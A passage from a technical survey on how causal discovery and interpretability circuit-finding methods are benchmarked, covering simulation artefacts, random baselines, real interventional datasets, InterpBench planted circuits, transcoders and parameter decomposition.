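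Both repairs keep varsortability near 0.5, but neither changes the random graphs themselves. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found another clue in those graphs, described in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*. They count each variable's "relatives", which are the variable itself, its direct and indirect causes, and everything that any of these affects. Under the causal faithfulness condition, these are the variables that it depends on statistically. In the collider A → C ← B, A has two relatives (itself and C), while C has three. An effect never has fewer relatives than its cause, and in random graphs with about one to five edges per variable it usually has more. Many published simulations use graphs in this range.

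The researchers sorted variables by how many others they were noticeably correlated with, then ran the usual regressions. On graphs with one or two edges per variable, this method performed nearly as well as FLOP, a leading score-based algorithm, on both standardised and internally standardised data. On data simulated with the onion method, it did at least as well as sorting by R² when the graphs were moderately sparse.

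Some real graphs contain this clue too. On a scale where 0.5 means no information, the researchers' examples ranged from 0.5 to 0.96. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that such patterns needn't be treated as flaws. If variance increases along the causal order in some field, an algorithm for that field should use it. They also point out that internal standardisation restricts the weights to a range where effects are more likely to nearly cancel, which hurts algorithms that rely on the causal faithfulness condition. They conjecture that no simulation can be free of such artefacts, and that a repair only moves them elsewhere.

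### Comparison with random guessing

A score can also mislead when nobody knows what a random graph would get. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, compared a graph with five variables and eight edges to 1,000 random graphs with seven edges each. If we ignore the direction of edges, six of the typical random graph's seven edges were among the eight real ones, which gives a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.75. These scores are close to what established algorithms get on simulated data.

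The expected scores from guessing are simple to calculate:

- expected precision = true edges / possible edges
- expected recall = estimated edges / possible edges

If a graph with five variables has eight of its ten possible edges, guessing has an expected precision of 0.8. If a graph with 50 variables has 100 of its 1,225 possible edges, the expected precision is 0.08. A precision of 0.5 would therefore be worse than guessing on the first graph and very good on the second. Petersen recommends reporting the results of random guesses alongside those of the algorithms. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) does this by pairing each estimated graph with a random graph that has the same number of edges.

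Sortnregress would easily have beaten random graphs. Beating them shows that an algorithm has extracted some information from the data, but that information could be an artifact of the simulation.

### Rankings depend on the settings

Kugler and colleagues compared FLOP, DirectLiNGAM and a version of sortnregress while changing the simulation. FLOP finds only the Markov equivalence class, so they picked a random graph from the class it returned. DirectLiNGAM can identify the direction of every edge, but only if the noise is not Gaussian.

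| Simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi graphs, non-Gaussian noise | FLOP beat DirectLiNGAM |
| Chains, same noise | DirectLiNGAM beat FLOP |
| Denser Erdős–Rényi graphs | FLOP quickly got worse, the others did not |
| Noise closer to Gaussian | DirectLiNGAM failed, the others were stable |
| Larger weights on chains | Sorting by variance improved, the others were stable |

FLOP outperformed DirectLiNGAM in the first comparison even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Erdős–Rényi graphs usually have small equivalence classes, so choosing a graph at random from the class causes little error. A chain of 50 variables belongs to a class of 50 graphs. On the chain, FLOP found the right connections but had to guess their direction.

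DirectLiNGAM assumes that noise is non-Gaussian, so making the noise more Gaussian gradually breaks that assumption. In 2023, Montagna and colleagues examined how algorithms behave when their assumptions are violated, but most comparisons still report only favourable conditions.

Tuning can favour an algorithm as well. NoTears discards any edge with an estimated weight below 0.3, which suits simulations where no true weight is below 0.5. When Ng and colleagues halved or quartered the true weights and used a million samples, the same cutoff removed real edges and increased the errors of every method they tried. They concluded that earlier comparisons with discrete search algorithms may have been unfair, because the cutoff implicitly relied on knowledge of the range of the weights.

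### Lessons for other benchmarks

Any benchmark should include a trivial baseline that cannot do the reasoning being tested. Random guessing is the minimum, but a baseline that exploits a known shortcut is a harder test. For example, *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) reports that its algorithm beat sorting variables by variance in three of four tests on 500-variable graphs. For circuits, suitable baselines would be a random circuit with the same number of edges and a circuit made of the parts with the largest activations.

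Researchers should also check whether the process that generated the test cases left clues to the right answer. One way is to make a change that should not affect the right answer, such as rescaling the variables, and see whether the scores change. Networks with a built-in circuit could have a similar problem if everything outside the circuit is inactive, because a method that kept only the active parts would score perfectly. Adding active parts that do an unrelated job would show whether a method was doing this.

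Finally, they should change the generator's settings one at a time until each method fails, and report where that happens. A ranking from a single generator may depend more on that generator's settings than on the methods. Each repair so far has left or created some other clue, so using several generators with different flaws is probably safer than looking for one with none.

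## What happened when causal discovery was tested on real interventions?

Data from a real experiment cannot contain clues left by a simulator. An experiment also tests whether a causal graph can predict what will happen if someone changes something, which is what people usually want from it. The basic procedure is to learn a graph from some of the data, use it to predict the result of an experiment the algorithm has not seen, and compare the prediction with the result.

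Researchers rarely tested causal discovery on real interventions. In *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019) surveyed 91 papers from 2014 to 2018 that evaluated causal methods. Only six combined real data with a measure of how well the method predicted interventions. In 16 of the 61 papers that used real data, researchers only checked whether the output seemed sensible.

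### Predicting what a database will do

Gentzel and colleagues built their own tests from software because they could run the same job under different settings. In one test, they ran 11,252 queries on a Postgres database under every combination of three settings, such as whether the database had an index. They recorded the running time and other outcomes, which gave them the true effect of each setting.

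They then hid most of these results. For each query they kept one combination of settings, with probabilities that depended on a feature of the query, much as an administrator might choose settings to suit the work. Each algorithm learned a graph from these records and predicted the outcomes if someone applied one setting to every query. The researchers scored the predictions by total variation distance (TVD):

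TVD = ½ · Σ |p(o | do(t)) − p̂(o | do(t))|

Here p is the true probability of outcome o under setting t, p̂ is the predicted probability, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If 70% of queries would be fast with an index and the graph predicts 50%, the TVD is ½ · (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

GES was the most accurate algorithm overall across the Postgres test and two similar ones, on Java programs and web requests. The researchers also tried the common compromise of fitting a model to real data and simulating new data from it. For Postgres, this changed the ranking of the algorithms, so even a simulation based on the real system was a poor guide to performance on it. The real test was still easier than most observational studies, because the researchers had chosen how the settings depended on the queries and had recorded the feature they used.

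Structural scores gave a different ranking from TVD. On 30 simulated graphs, neither SHD nor SID put GES ahead of PC or max-min hill-climbing, but GES consistently had the most accurate predictions. To see why the scores disagree, Gentzel and colleagues started with the correct arrows from settings to outcomes in each software system. They then either drew arrows from one setting to every outcome or deleted all of that setting's arrows. The median results were:

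| System | Error | SHD | SID | Total TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Extra arrows | 3 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Java | Missing arrows | 2 | 5 | 0.41 |
| Postgres | Extra arrows | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Postgres | Missing arrows | 4 | 6 | 0.35 |
| Web requests | Extra arrows | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Web requests | Missing arrows | 3 | 6 | 0.25 |

For the Java programs, structural Hamming distance (SHD) ranks the graph with missing arrows above the one with extra arrows, although the predictions from the graph with missing arrows are more than twice as far off. Structural intervention distance (SID) gives the graph with extra arrows a perfect score, but those arrows made the predictions worse because the model had to estimate more quantities from only 473 programs.

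### How interventions narrow the choice

Researchers can also use experiments to learn the graph. Observation alone cannot distinguish the chain X → Y → Z from the fork X ← Y → Z or the backwards chain X ← Y ← Z. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) shows when experiments can distinguish such graphs. Setting a variable from outside cuts every arrow into it, because its usual causes no longer affect it. Two graphs that observation cannot distinguish remain indistinguishable only if, after each experiment's cuts, they still have the same edges, ignoring direction.

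| Graph | Edges left after setting X | Edges left after setting Y |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | X – Y and Y – Z | Y – Z |
| X ← Y → Z | Y – Z | X – Y and Y – Z |
| X ← Y ← Z | Y – Z | X – Y |

Setting X distinguishes the chain from the other two graphs but not those two from each other. Setting Y distinguishes all three. The researchers also need observational data, or at least experiments on other variables, because if every sample came from an experiment that set X, an arrow into X would look the same as no connection.

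Hauser and Bühlmann's algorithm, GIES (Greedy Interventional Equivalence Search), extends GES to this mixture of data. When it scores a graph, it leaves out a variable's parents in any sample where the experimenter set that variable. It adds, removes and reverses edges in turn until the score stops improving. GIES uses more information than GES but lacks its guarantee. *Permutation-based Causal Inference Algorithms with Interventions* (2017) proves that GIES can return the wrong class even with unlimited data that satisfy the causal faithfulness condition.

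### A protein network without an agreed answer

The best-known real dataset comes from a 2005 study by Karen Sachs and colleagues, who measured 11 signalling molecules in individual human immune cells. They took the measurements under two ordinary conditions and seven in which a chemical activated or blocked a particular molecule. *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* reports that the Sachs team's algorithm found 17 connections, all with some support in earlier studies, and missed three that biologists expected.

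Later researchers have treated the accepted network as the truth, but they use different versions of it. It has 17 edges in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026), 18 in *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* and 20 in *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints*. *Bayesian Network Structure Learning Method Based on Causal Direction Graph* also uses 20 edges but labels only 17 of them high-confidence. An algorithm that returned all 20 would have no errors when scored against the 20-edge version, but three false edges when scored against the 17-edge version.

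*Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* also gives reasons to doubt the edges that every version includes: the chemicals may have affected molecules other than their targets, signals may travel in loops, unmeasured molecules may be common causes, and the accepted network does not fully match the experimental data. A low score on this dataset could therefore reflect errors in the algorithm or in the accepted network. Checking predictions against the experimental data instead doesn't fully solve the problem, because if a chemical acted on several molecules, its effects are not a fair test of predictions about one.

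### Silencing genes

Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) designed *CausalBench* so that its main scores would not need an accepted graph. They used data from two human cell lines in which biologists had silenced genes one at a time, 622 in one line and 383 in the other, with more than 160,000 cells per line. They kept 20% of the cells for testing and scored each graph in two ways:

- Mean Wasserstein distance: for each predicted arrow A → B, they compared gene B's activity in cells where A was silent with its activity in untreated cells. The Wasserstein distance is how far the values in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group. A higher mean indicates that the graph has found stronger effects.
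- False omission rate: they sampled pairs of genes with no path from A to B in the graph and counted how often silencing A changed B significantly. Lower is better, but even a correct graph would score about 5%, because the tests used a 5% significance threshold.

A graph with a few strong arrows does well on the Wasserstein distance but has a high false omission rate. Some false arrows also score well on the Wasserstein distance. If A affects C only through B, a direct arrow from A to C is still scored on A's whole effect on C.

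Some methods received only data from untreated cells, while others also received data from the gene-silencing experiments. GIES did no better than GES on either cell line. In the combined rankings of 12 methods, the same three took the top places on both cell lines. The table lists them along with GES and GIES:

| Method | Uses the experiments? | Rank on K562 cells | Rank on RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
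| GRNBoost, which predicts each gene from the others | No | 1 | 2 |
| Sortnregress, the baseline that sorts by variance | No | 3 | 1 |
| DCDI-G, a neural network method | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| GES | No | 5 | 11 |
| GIES | Yes | 7 | 12 |

Chevalley and colleagues concluded that methods given interventional data did not outperform those without it, contrary to results on simulated data. This is more surprising because they split the cells within each experiment into training and test sets. For every gene in the test, the interventional methods were trained on other cells in which that gene was silenced, so they did not have to predict a new experiment. *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?* (2026) notes that in a second gene benchmark, geneRNIB, methods based on correlation again matched or beat causal ones.

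The experiments may still have been informative despite this result. Most of the methods could not handle so many genes at once, so the researchers ran them on small groups of genes and joined the results. This turns genes outside a group into hidden causes. Genes also regulate one another in loops, which most of the methods assume doesn't happen. A later method called Mean Difference ranks pairs of genes by how much silencing one changes the average activity of the other, and it became one of the benchmark's top performers. It clearly benefits from the experiments, but it also has an advantage because the Wasserstein distance used for scoring measures nearly the same thing.

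*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested several of these methods on simulated and real cells. With ten simulated genes and no measurement noise, every method that used interventions beat GRNBoost2, which did not use them. Their scores ranged from 0.76 for GIES to 0.92 for AVICI, compared with 0.53 for GRNBoost2, on a measure that combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. With 40 genes and a different type of graph, GIES fell to 0.30, the lowest score of any method. On real melanoma cells, the methods performed unreliably. Sprengel and Velten attribute this to noise and the difficulty of handling many genes, so the advantage of interventional data in simulations may depend on unusually clean measurements.

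### Devices with known causes

Researchers are unsure of the true causal graph for proteins and genes. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) instead built two computer-controlled devices that are simple enough to understand. One is a tunnel containing lights, polarising filters and light sensors, and it has 41 variables plus images. The other is a wind tunnel with fans and pressure sensors, and it has 32 variables. The researchers worked out each device's causal graph from physics and checked it with randomised experiments. They are less sure about pairs of variables with no arrow between them, because some effects may be too weak to detect.

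When run on 10,000 observations from the light tunnel, GES found the strong linear effects of the main light source on the sensors and the electric current, but did poorly on the effects of the filters and small extra lights. UT-IGSP, which also used interventional data, had the same difficulties, even with the settings that best matched the true graph. The light passing through two polarising filters depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them, so turning a filter can either raise or lower the reading. Both algorithms used linear Gaussian methods, which can miss such effects. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method, which can fit curves, had much lower SHD and SID than its competitors on eight of the tunnel's variables.

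The wind tunnel result is harder to explain. The PCMCI+ algorithm did about as well as random guessing on data recorded over time, the kind it was designed for.

Gamella and colleagues also compared simulated and real data for the same physical law, using an algorithm that searches for formulas rather than causal graphs. The algorithm found the right formula in all five runs on simulated measurements of the filters, but on real measurements the formula it found depended on its random starting point.

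The wind tunnel can also adjust its fans to keep the pressure constant, like the thermostat that hides the effect of the weather. This lets researchers study cancelling effects in a real system. But the devices are small and simple, and Gamella and colleagues regard them as a sanity check. It is a bad sign if an algorithm fails on them, but an algorithm that succeeds may still fail on something as complicated as a cell.

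### Pretrained methods change the ranking

Some recent methods learn to recognise causal graphs by training on large collections of datasets, most of them simulated. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArena*, compared seven of these and 11 other methods on 1,200 simulated systems. They also used 13 real datasets, including the Sachs data and both causal chambers. The table gives the average F1 scores of three pretrained methods on observational data:

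| Method | Three kinds of simulation | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.52 to 0.63 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.41 to 0.43 | 0.39 |

FoundCause was the best method on all three kinds of simulation but did much worse than the other two methods on real data. Li and colleagues warn that a pretrained method can score well partly because the test resembles its training data.

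Seven of the real datasets included interventions. Adding the interventional data improved the scores of TabCausal and three other methods but made almost no difference to GIES, so the finding from CausalBench doesn't apply to every method. With the added data, TabCausal had the best average score (0.46). *TabCausal* (2026), the paper that introduced the method, also ranks it first, but it draws on the same 13 datasets and so adds little independent support. The averages are too unreliable to establish a new best method overall, because four of the seven interventional datasets come from a single software application, scores varied widely between datasets, and nobody has independently verified all the published graphs.

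### Checking an algorithm against itself

Without a known graph or an experiment, researchers can still check whether an algorithm's results contradict each other. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) proposes running the algorithm on overlapping sets of variables and checking whether one larger graph could account for all the results.

One example uses PC and four variables, X, Y, Z₁ and Z₂. Suppose Y is independent of Z₂, in violation of the causal faithfulness condition. PC concludes that X causes Y when given only X, Y and Z₁, but that Y causes X when given only X, Y and Z₂. At least one of these graphs must be wrong. More data would not reveal the error, because the independence is real and PC would return the same two graphs.

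Their incompatibility score is roughly the share of pairs of variables for which the graphs conflict about the effect of one on the other. The researchers tested it on RCD, an algorithm that allows for hidden causes, using 100 simulated datasets that met RCD's assumptions. Even on these datasets, RCD often produced graphs that conflicted with each other. Graphs with worse incompatibility scores tended to have a higher SHD, with a correlation of 0.52 after accounting for the density of the true graph. The score explains only about a quarter of the remaining variation in SHD. When the researchers used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, they picked the more accurate one for 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one for 28%.

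They also applied four algorithms to the Sachs data. Those with good compatibility scores were closest to the accepted network, but this isn't much evidence, because they tested only four algorithms and the network is disputed.

An algorithm can pass this test without learning anything about causes. Faller and colleagues describe one that sorts variables by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It draws an arrow from each variable to every later one and allows for a hidden common cause of every pair. Leaving out a variable does not change the order of the others, whether they are sorted by entropy or alphabetically, so the graphs it draws for different subsets of variables are always compatible.

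Circuit searches could fail in the same way. Lange and colleagues suspect that CLTs systematically skip intermediate steps. If so, CLT circuits for overlapping sets of features could be fully consistent with each other and still all omit the same step.

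## What do networks with a known circuit show?

To catch errors that consistency checks miss, researchers can test a method on a network whose circuit they already know. There are three main ways to get one:

- compile a program directly into a network's weights
- train a network to follow a chosen circuit
- train a network on a task so simple that its solution is hardly in doubt

### Compiling a program

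*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that takes short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program has two steps:

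1. Mark each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point.

Tracr turns the first step into an MLP and the second into an attention head, puts them in layers in that order, and gives each variable its own direction in the residual stream. The model has 14 residual dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each step's result. The correct circuit is the MLP followed by the head, and the model's other attention and MLP layers do nothing.

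Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that, unlike real networks, compiled transformers have mostly zero weights and activations and no features in superposition. A method such as Edge Pruning, which recovered two Tracr circuits perfectly, could do well on them just by discarding whatever is inactive. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. This put some of the less important features into superposition, but the parts that were entirely zero stayed zero.

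### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to implement Tracr programs. Their benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. They assigned each step of a program to a particular head or MLP and used interchange interventions during training to enforce the assignment.

Take the program that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens. On the base input "xaxa", its final answer is 1/2. If someone replaces the marks from its first step with those from the source input "xxxx", the answer becomes 1. The transformer should behave in the same way when someone copies the activation of the matching MLP from its run on "xxxx" into its run on "xaxa". The training loss penalises any difference:

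L_interchange = Σ Loss(program's output on b with V taken from s, transformer's output on b with Π(V) taken from s)

Here b is the base input, s is the source input, V is a step of the program, and Π(V) is the part of the transformer assigned to that step.

This loss never tests the parts that have no assigned step. Suppose the target is 3x + 2 and the assigned part computes it correctly, but one spare part adds x to the output and another subtracts x. The two spare parts cancel whenever the assigned part is patched, so the loss is zero. But patching either spare part would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss:

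L_strict = Σ Loss(correct output for b, transformer's output on b with U taken from s)

where U is a part with no assigned step. A third loss rewards correct answers when nobody intervenes. They trained the 16 main models until they passed all the interchange tests on held-out inputs.

The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. For the fraction task, the KL divergence between the trained model's weight distribution and an ordinary network's was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

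### How the search methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on the 16 main models. Each method has a setting that makes its circuits larger or smaller, so they varied it and plotted the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included. Their measure was the area under this curve (AUROC). It is 1 if a method ranks every true edge above every false one, and about 0.5 if it guesses. ACDC and EAP-IG came out on top:

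| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 54% | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |

EAP was clearly the worst. The top three scored nearly the same, so their order shouldn't be taken too seriously. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both versions of Subnetwork Probing, but its advantage over the edge version is below their own threshold for a small effect. The node version was also at a disadvantage because the researchers scored it on edges, counting an edge as selected whenever both of its nodes were.

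### Clues in the planted circuits

Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to pass every test. EAP and Subnetwork Probing rely on gradients, while ACDC doesn't. Part of the ranking may therefore come from how the models were made, much as high varsortability helped some causal discovery algorithms. Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, since EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well.

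The strictness loss may leave a more obvious clue, since it trains the spare parts to have no effect. In the 16 main models, patching a spare part changed at most 9% of answers and usually none. In 11 of the models, patching any assigned part changed practically all answers. A trivial method that patched each part once and kept those that mattered would find most of the right nodes. Gupta and colleagues did not report such a baseline, or one that keeps the parts with the largest activations. Without these baselines, it is hard to know how much of a high score reflects a method's ability to find difficult circuits.

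The circuits are also tiny. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the InterpBench models and counted an average of 1.94 components (heads and MLPs) per circuit, with only one in some circuits.

GPT-2 small is very different from the InterpBench models. When Gupta and colleagues patched single heads on the IOI task, heads in the published circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, compared with 0.9% for other heads, and some heads outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. A likely reason is redundancy, such as the backup heads, which InterpBench's training discourages. The original strictness loss patched one part outside the circuit at a time, which still allowed backups, so for 69 later models they patched a random half of those parts at once. Discouraging redundancy makes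 the known circuit more trustworthy, but it also removes one of the main reasons search methods disagree on real models.

### Is the planted circuit the right answer?

Gupta and colleagues also ablated everything outside the planted circuits, replacing each activation with its average. On the 14 classification tasks, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. On the fraction task, accuracy was zero when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value and 84% when they had to be within 0.25.

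A standard test of circuit faithfulness would therefore have rejected some of the circuits the researchers planted. One reason may be that training patched parts one at a time, so ablating many at once produces activations the model has never had to handle. Spare parts can also contribute a constant that the rest of the model relies on. When the researchers set single activations to zero instead, some spare parts had large effects. They acknowledge that these effects may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true, although zero ablation is known to be unreliable.

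Even a true circuit may not be the only valid one. The training controls what each head does as a whole but not how it does it. A head could do its step by changing where it attends, what it copies, or both. Gupta and colleagues merged these parts into whole heads before scoring, so InterpBench can't be used to settle a dispute about what happens inside a head. Méloux and colleagues found 85 working circuits in one small XOR network, so a method could also score lower for returning a different circuit that works equally well.

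### A transcoder that memorised an input

With a simple enough task, researchers can skip the planting and just see whether a method finds the obvious solution. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) used a network that takes the absolute value of each input. It needs two neurons per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of them zero, learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature just for p:

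output = p · ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the input p gives p · x = 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it correctly outputs p. If only one of the three inputs is 1, then p · x = 1 and the feature is inactive. The ordinary features for the first three inputs shifted so that they no longer responded to p. This left one feature active on p instead of three, which lowered the sparsity penalty. The transcoder had therefore memorised p, even though the network treats p like any other input.

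Both give the same output for p, but they respond differently to a small change. If the first input drops from 1 to 0.9, the network's first output drops to 0.9 and the others stay at 1. In the transcoder, p · x drops to 2.9, so all three outputs drop to 0.9. The Jacobian, the matrix of these responses, shows the difference. For the first three inputs and outputs, the two matrices are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
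|---|---|---|---|
| Network, output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network, output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network, output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transcoder, each output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah proposed adding a penalty for this mismatch to the transcoder's training, which he called Jacobian matching:

penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the transcoder's output is perfect. Computing whole Jacobians would take a great deal of compute for a real model. Olah instead multiplied both matrices by a random vector v and penalised ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖², which takes little compute and is proportional to the full penalty on average.

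The penalty removed the memorised feature in the toy model, although the features for the first three inputs were still slightly off. Olah described the work as very preliminary and gave two reasons for caution. First, a transcoder could improve its Jacobian match artificially by adding features with large weights and very negative biases. These features would barely activate, so some sparsity penalties would hardly increase, but they could still change the Jacobian a lot. Second, if a network uses superposition to spread one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will include small responses related to those other things. A good transcoder should leave those responses out, so a perfect match isn't the goal. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 for a transcoder in Gemma 3 4B, which is low but hard to interpret because nobody knows how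 high it should be.

### Recovering mechanisms from the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into components, so it needs no substitute like a transcoder. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, then trains those few to reproduce the network's output. A separate penalty keeps each component simple.

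One test of APD used a network that compresses five inputs, most of them usually zero, into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each input has its own column in the weight matrix, and that column matters only when the input is active, so the five columns are natural candidates for the true mechanisms. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns but were about 11% too short.

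Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the gradient estimates with random ablation. Their method, SPD, trains a small network to predict each component's importance g, from 0 to 1, on each input. It then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training penalises both changes to the network's output and high importance values, so a component should be rated important only if the network needs it. On the five-input network, SPD matched the columns' directions perfectly and their lengths to within 1%. It also worked when the researchers added an extra matrix that simply passed the two dimensions along, a case where APD failed.

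In another test, the right answer was less clear. A network with 50 neurons learned to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs. Both methods split the weights going into the neurons into 100 components, one per input. For the weights coming out of the neurons, APD again found about 100 components, while SPD found what appeared to be one large component needed for every input.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say they were unsure at first which answer was correct. They now favour SPD's, partly because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and attribute APD's answer to a poorly chosen setting. They may be right, but this part of the test can't show that SPD recovers a known mechanism, because the researchers used SPD's output to decide what the mechanism was. SPD's answer also depended on a setting. When the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD split the outgoing weights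 into roughly one component per input, much as APD had, though the reconstruction got worse.

#### From toy transformers to a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer trained on a copying task. A special token appears twice, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. With one attention head per layer, the model has to use the same two-step method as induction heads.

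SPD recovered both steps. It decomposed six matrices, using one component each for five of them and 11 for the other, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. SPD also needed fewer components to match the model's output than a simple baseline, a greedy search using a standard matrix factorisation. But the first layer's attention in the decomposed model did not closely match the original's, perhaps because the task depends on attention from only one position in that layer. Christensen and Smith note that the ground truth is difficult to establish even for toy transformers, and that most of their evidence comes from ablation.

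The largest test so far is on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 active components, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. The paper's method, VPD, extends SPD with an adversary that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage. This is meant to catch components that cancel each other, which would look unimportant if they were only removed together.

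Nobody knows the true circuits of this model, so Bushnaq and colleagues could only measure how well the components held up:

| What they did to the supposedly unimportant components | Result |
|---|---|
| Removed them all | Prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute |
| Let the adversary search for 20 steps | KL divergence from the original model of 0.83 |
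| Let the adversary search for 160 steps | KL divergence of 25.3 |

The last result means the output bore almost no relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every possible attack, but they don't claim that this one is robust to a long search.

They also replaced all four MLPs at once and compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. VPD lost less performance at the same level of sparsity, regardless of how they counted the active parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer. When they trained all the methods on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it was more robust than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

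### Networks trained to have simple circuits

Researchers can also train a network to be simple enough that they can read its circuits directly. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

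One study used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, it trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The nodes were as small as single neurons and single attention-head channels. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

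The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP produces two signals, one that marks any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues' best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is correct, the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket, because the extra tokens dilute the average. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could therefore use the circuit to predict how the full model would behave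 on inputs they had not used to find it.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can also be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way.

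#### Readable but unfaithful circuits

A 2026 replication, using models trained on simple English stories, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits that look interpretable. It also gave four reasons to doubt that the pruned circuits show what the full model does:

- **Pruning can find a circuit for a nonsense task.** The model had to predict "is" after male names and "when" after female names. A circuit of about 30 nodes was over 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.
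- **Circuits can lack important attention patterns.** In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token, which still worked because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names.
- **Nodes can change roles.** One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.
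- **Circuits can generalise differently.** In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The names used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the accuracy target, but many of their circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those prompts.

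InterpBench lacks a control like the nonsense task. The last result is especially damaging because any of those circuits would have looked fine on the original prompts, and only the random starting point determined which one the search found.

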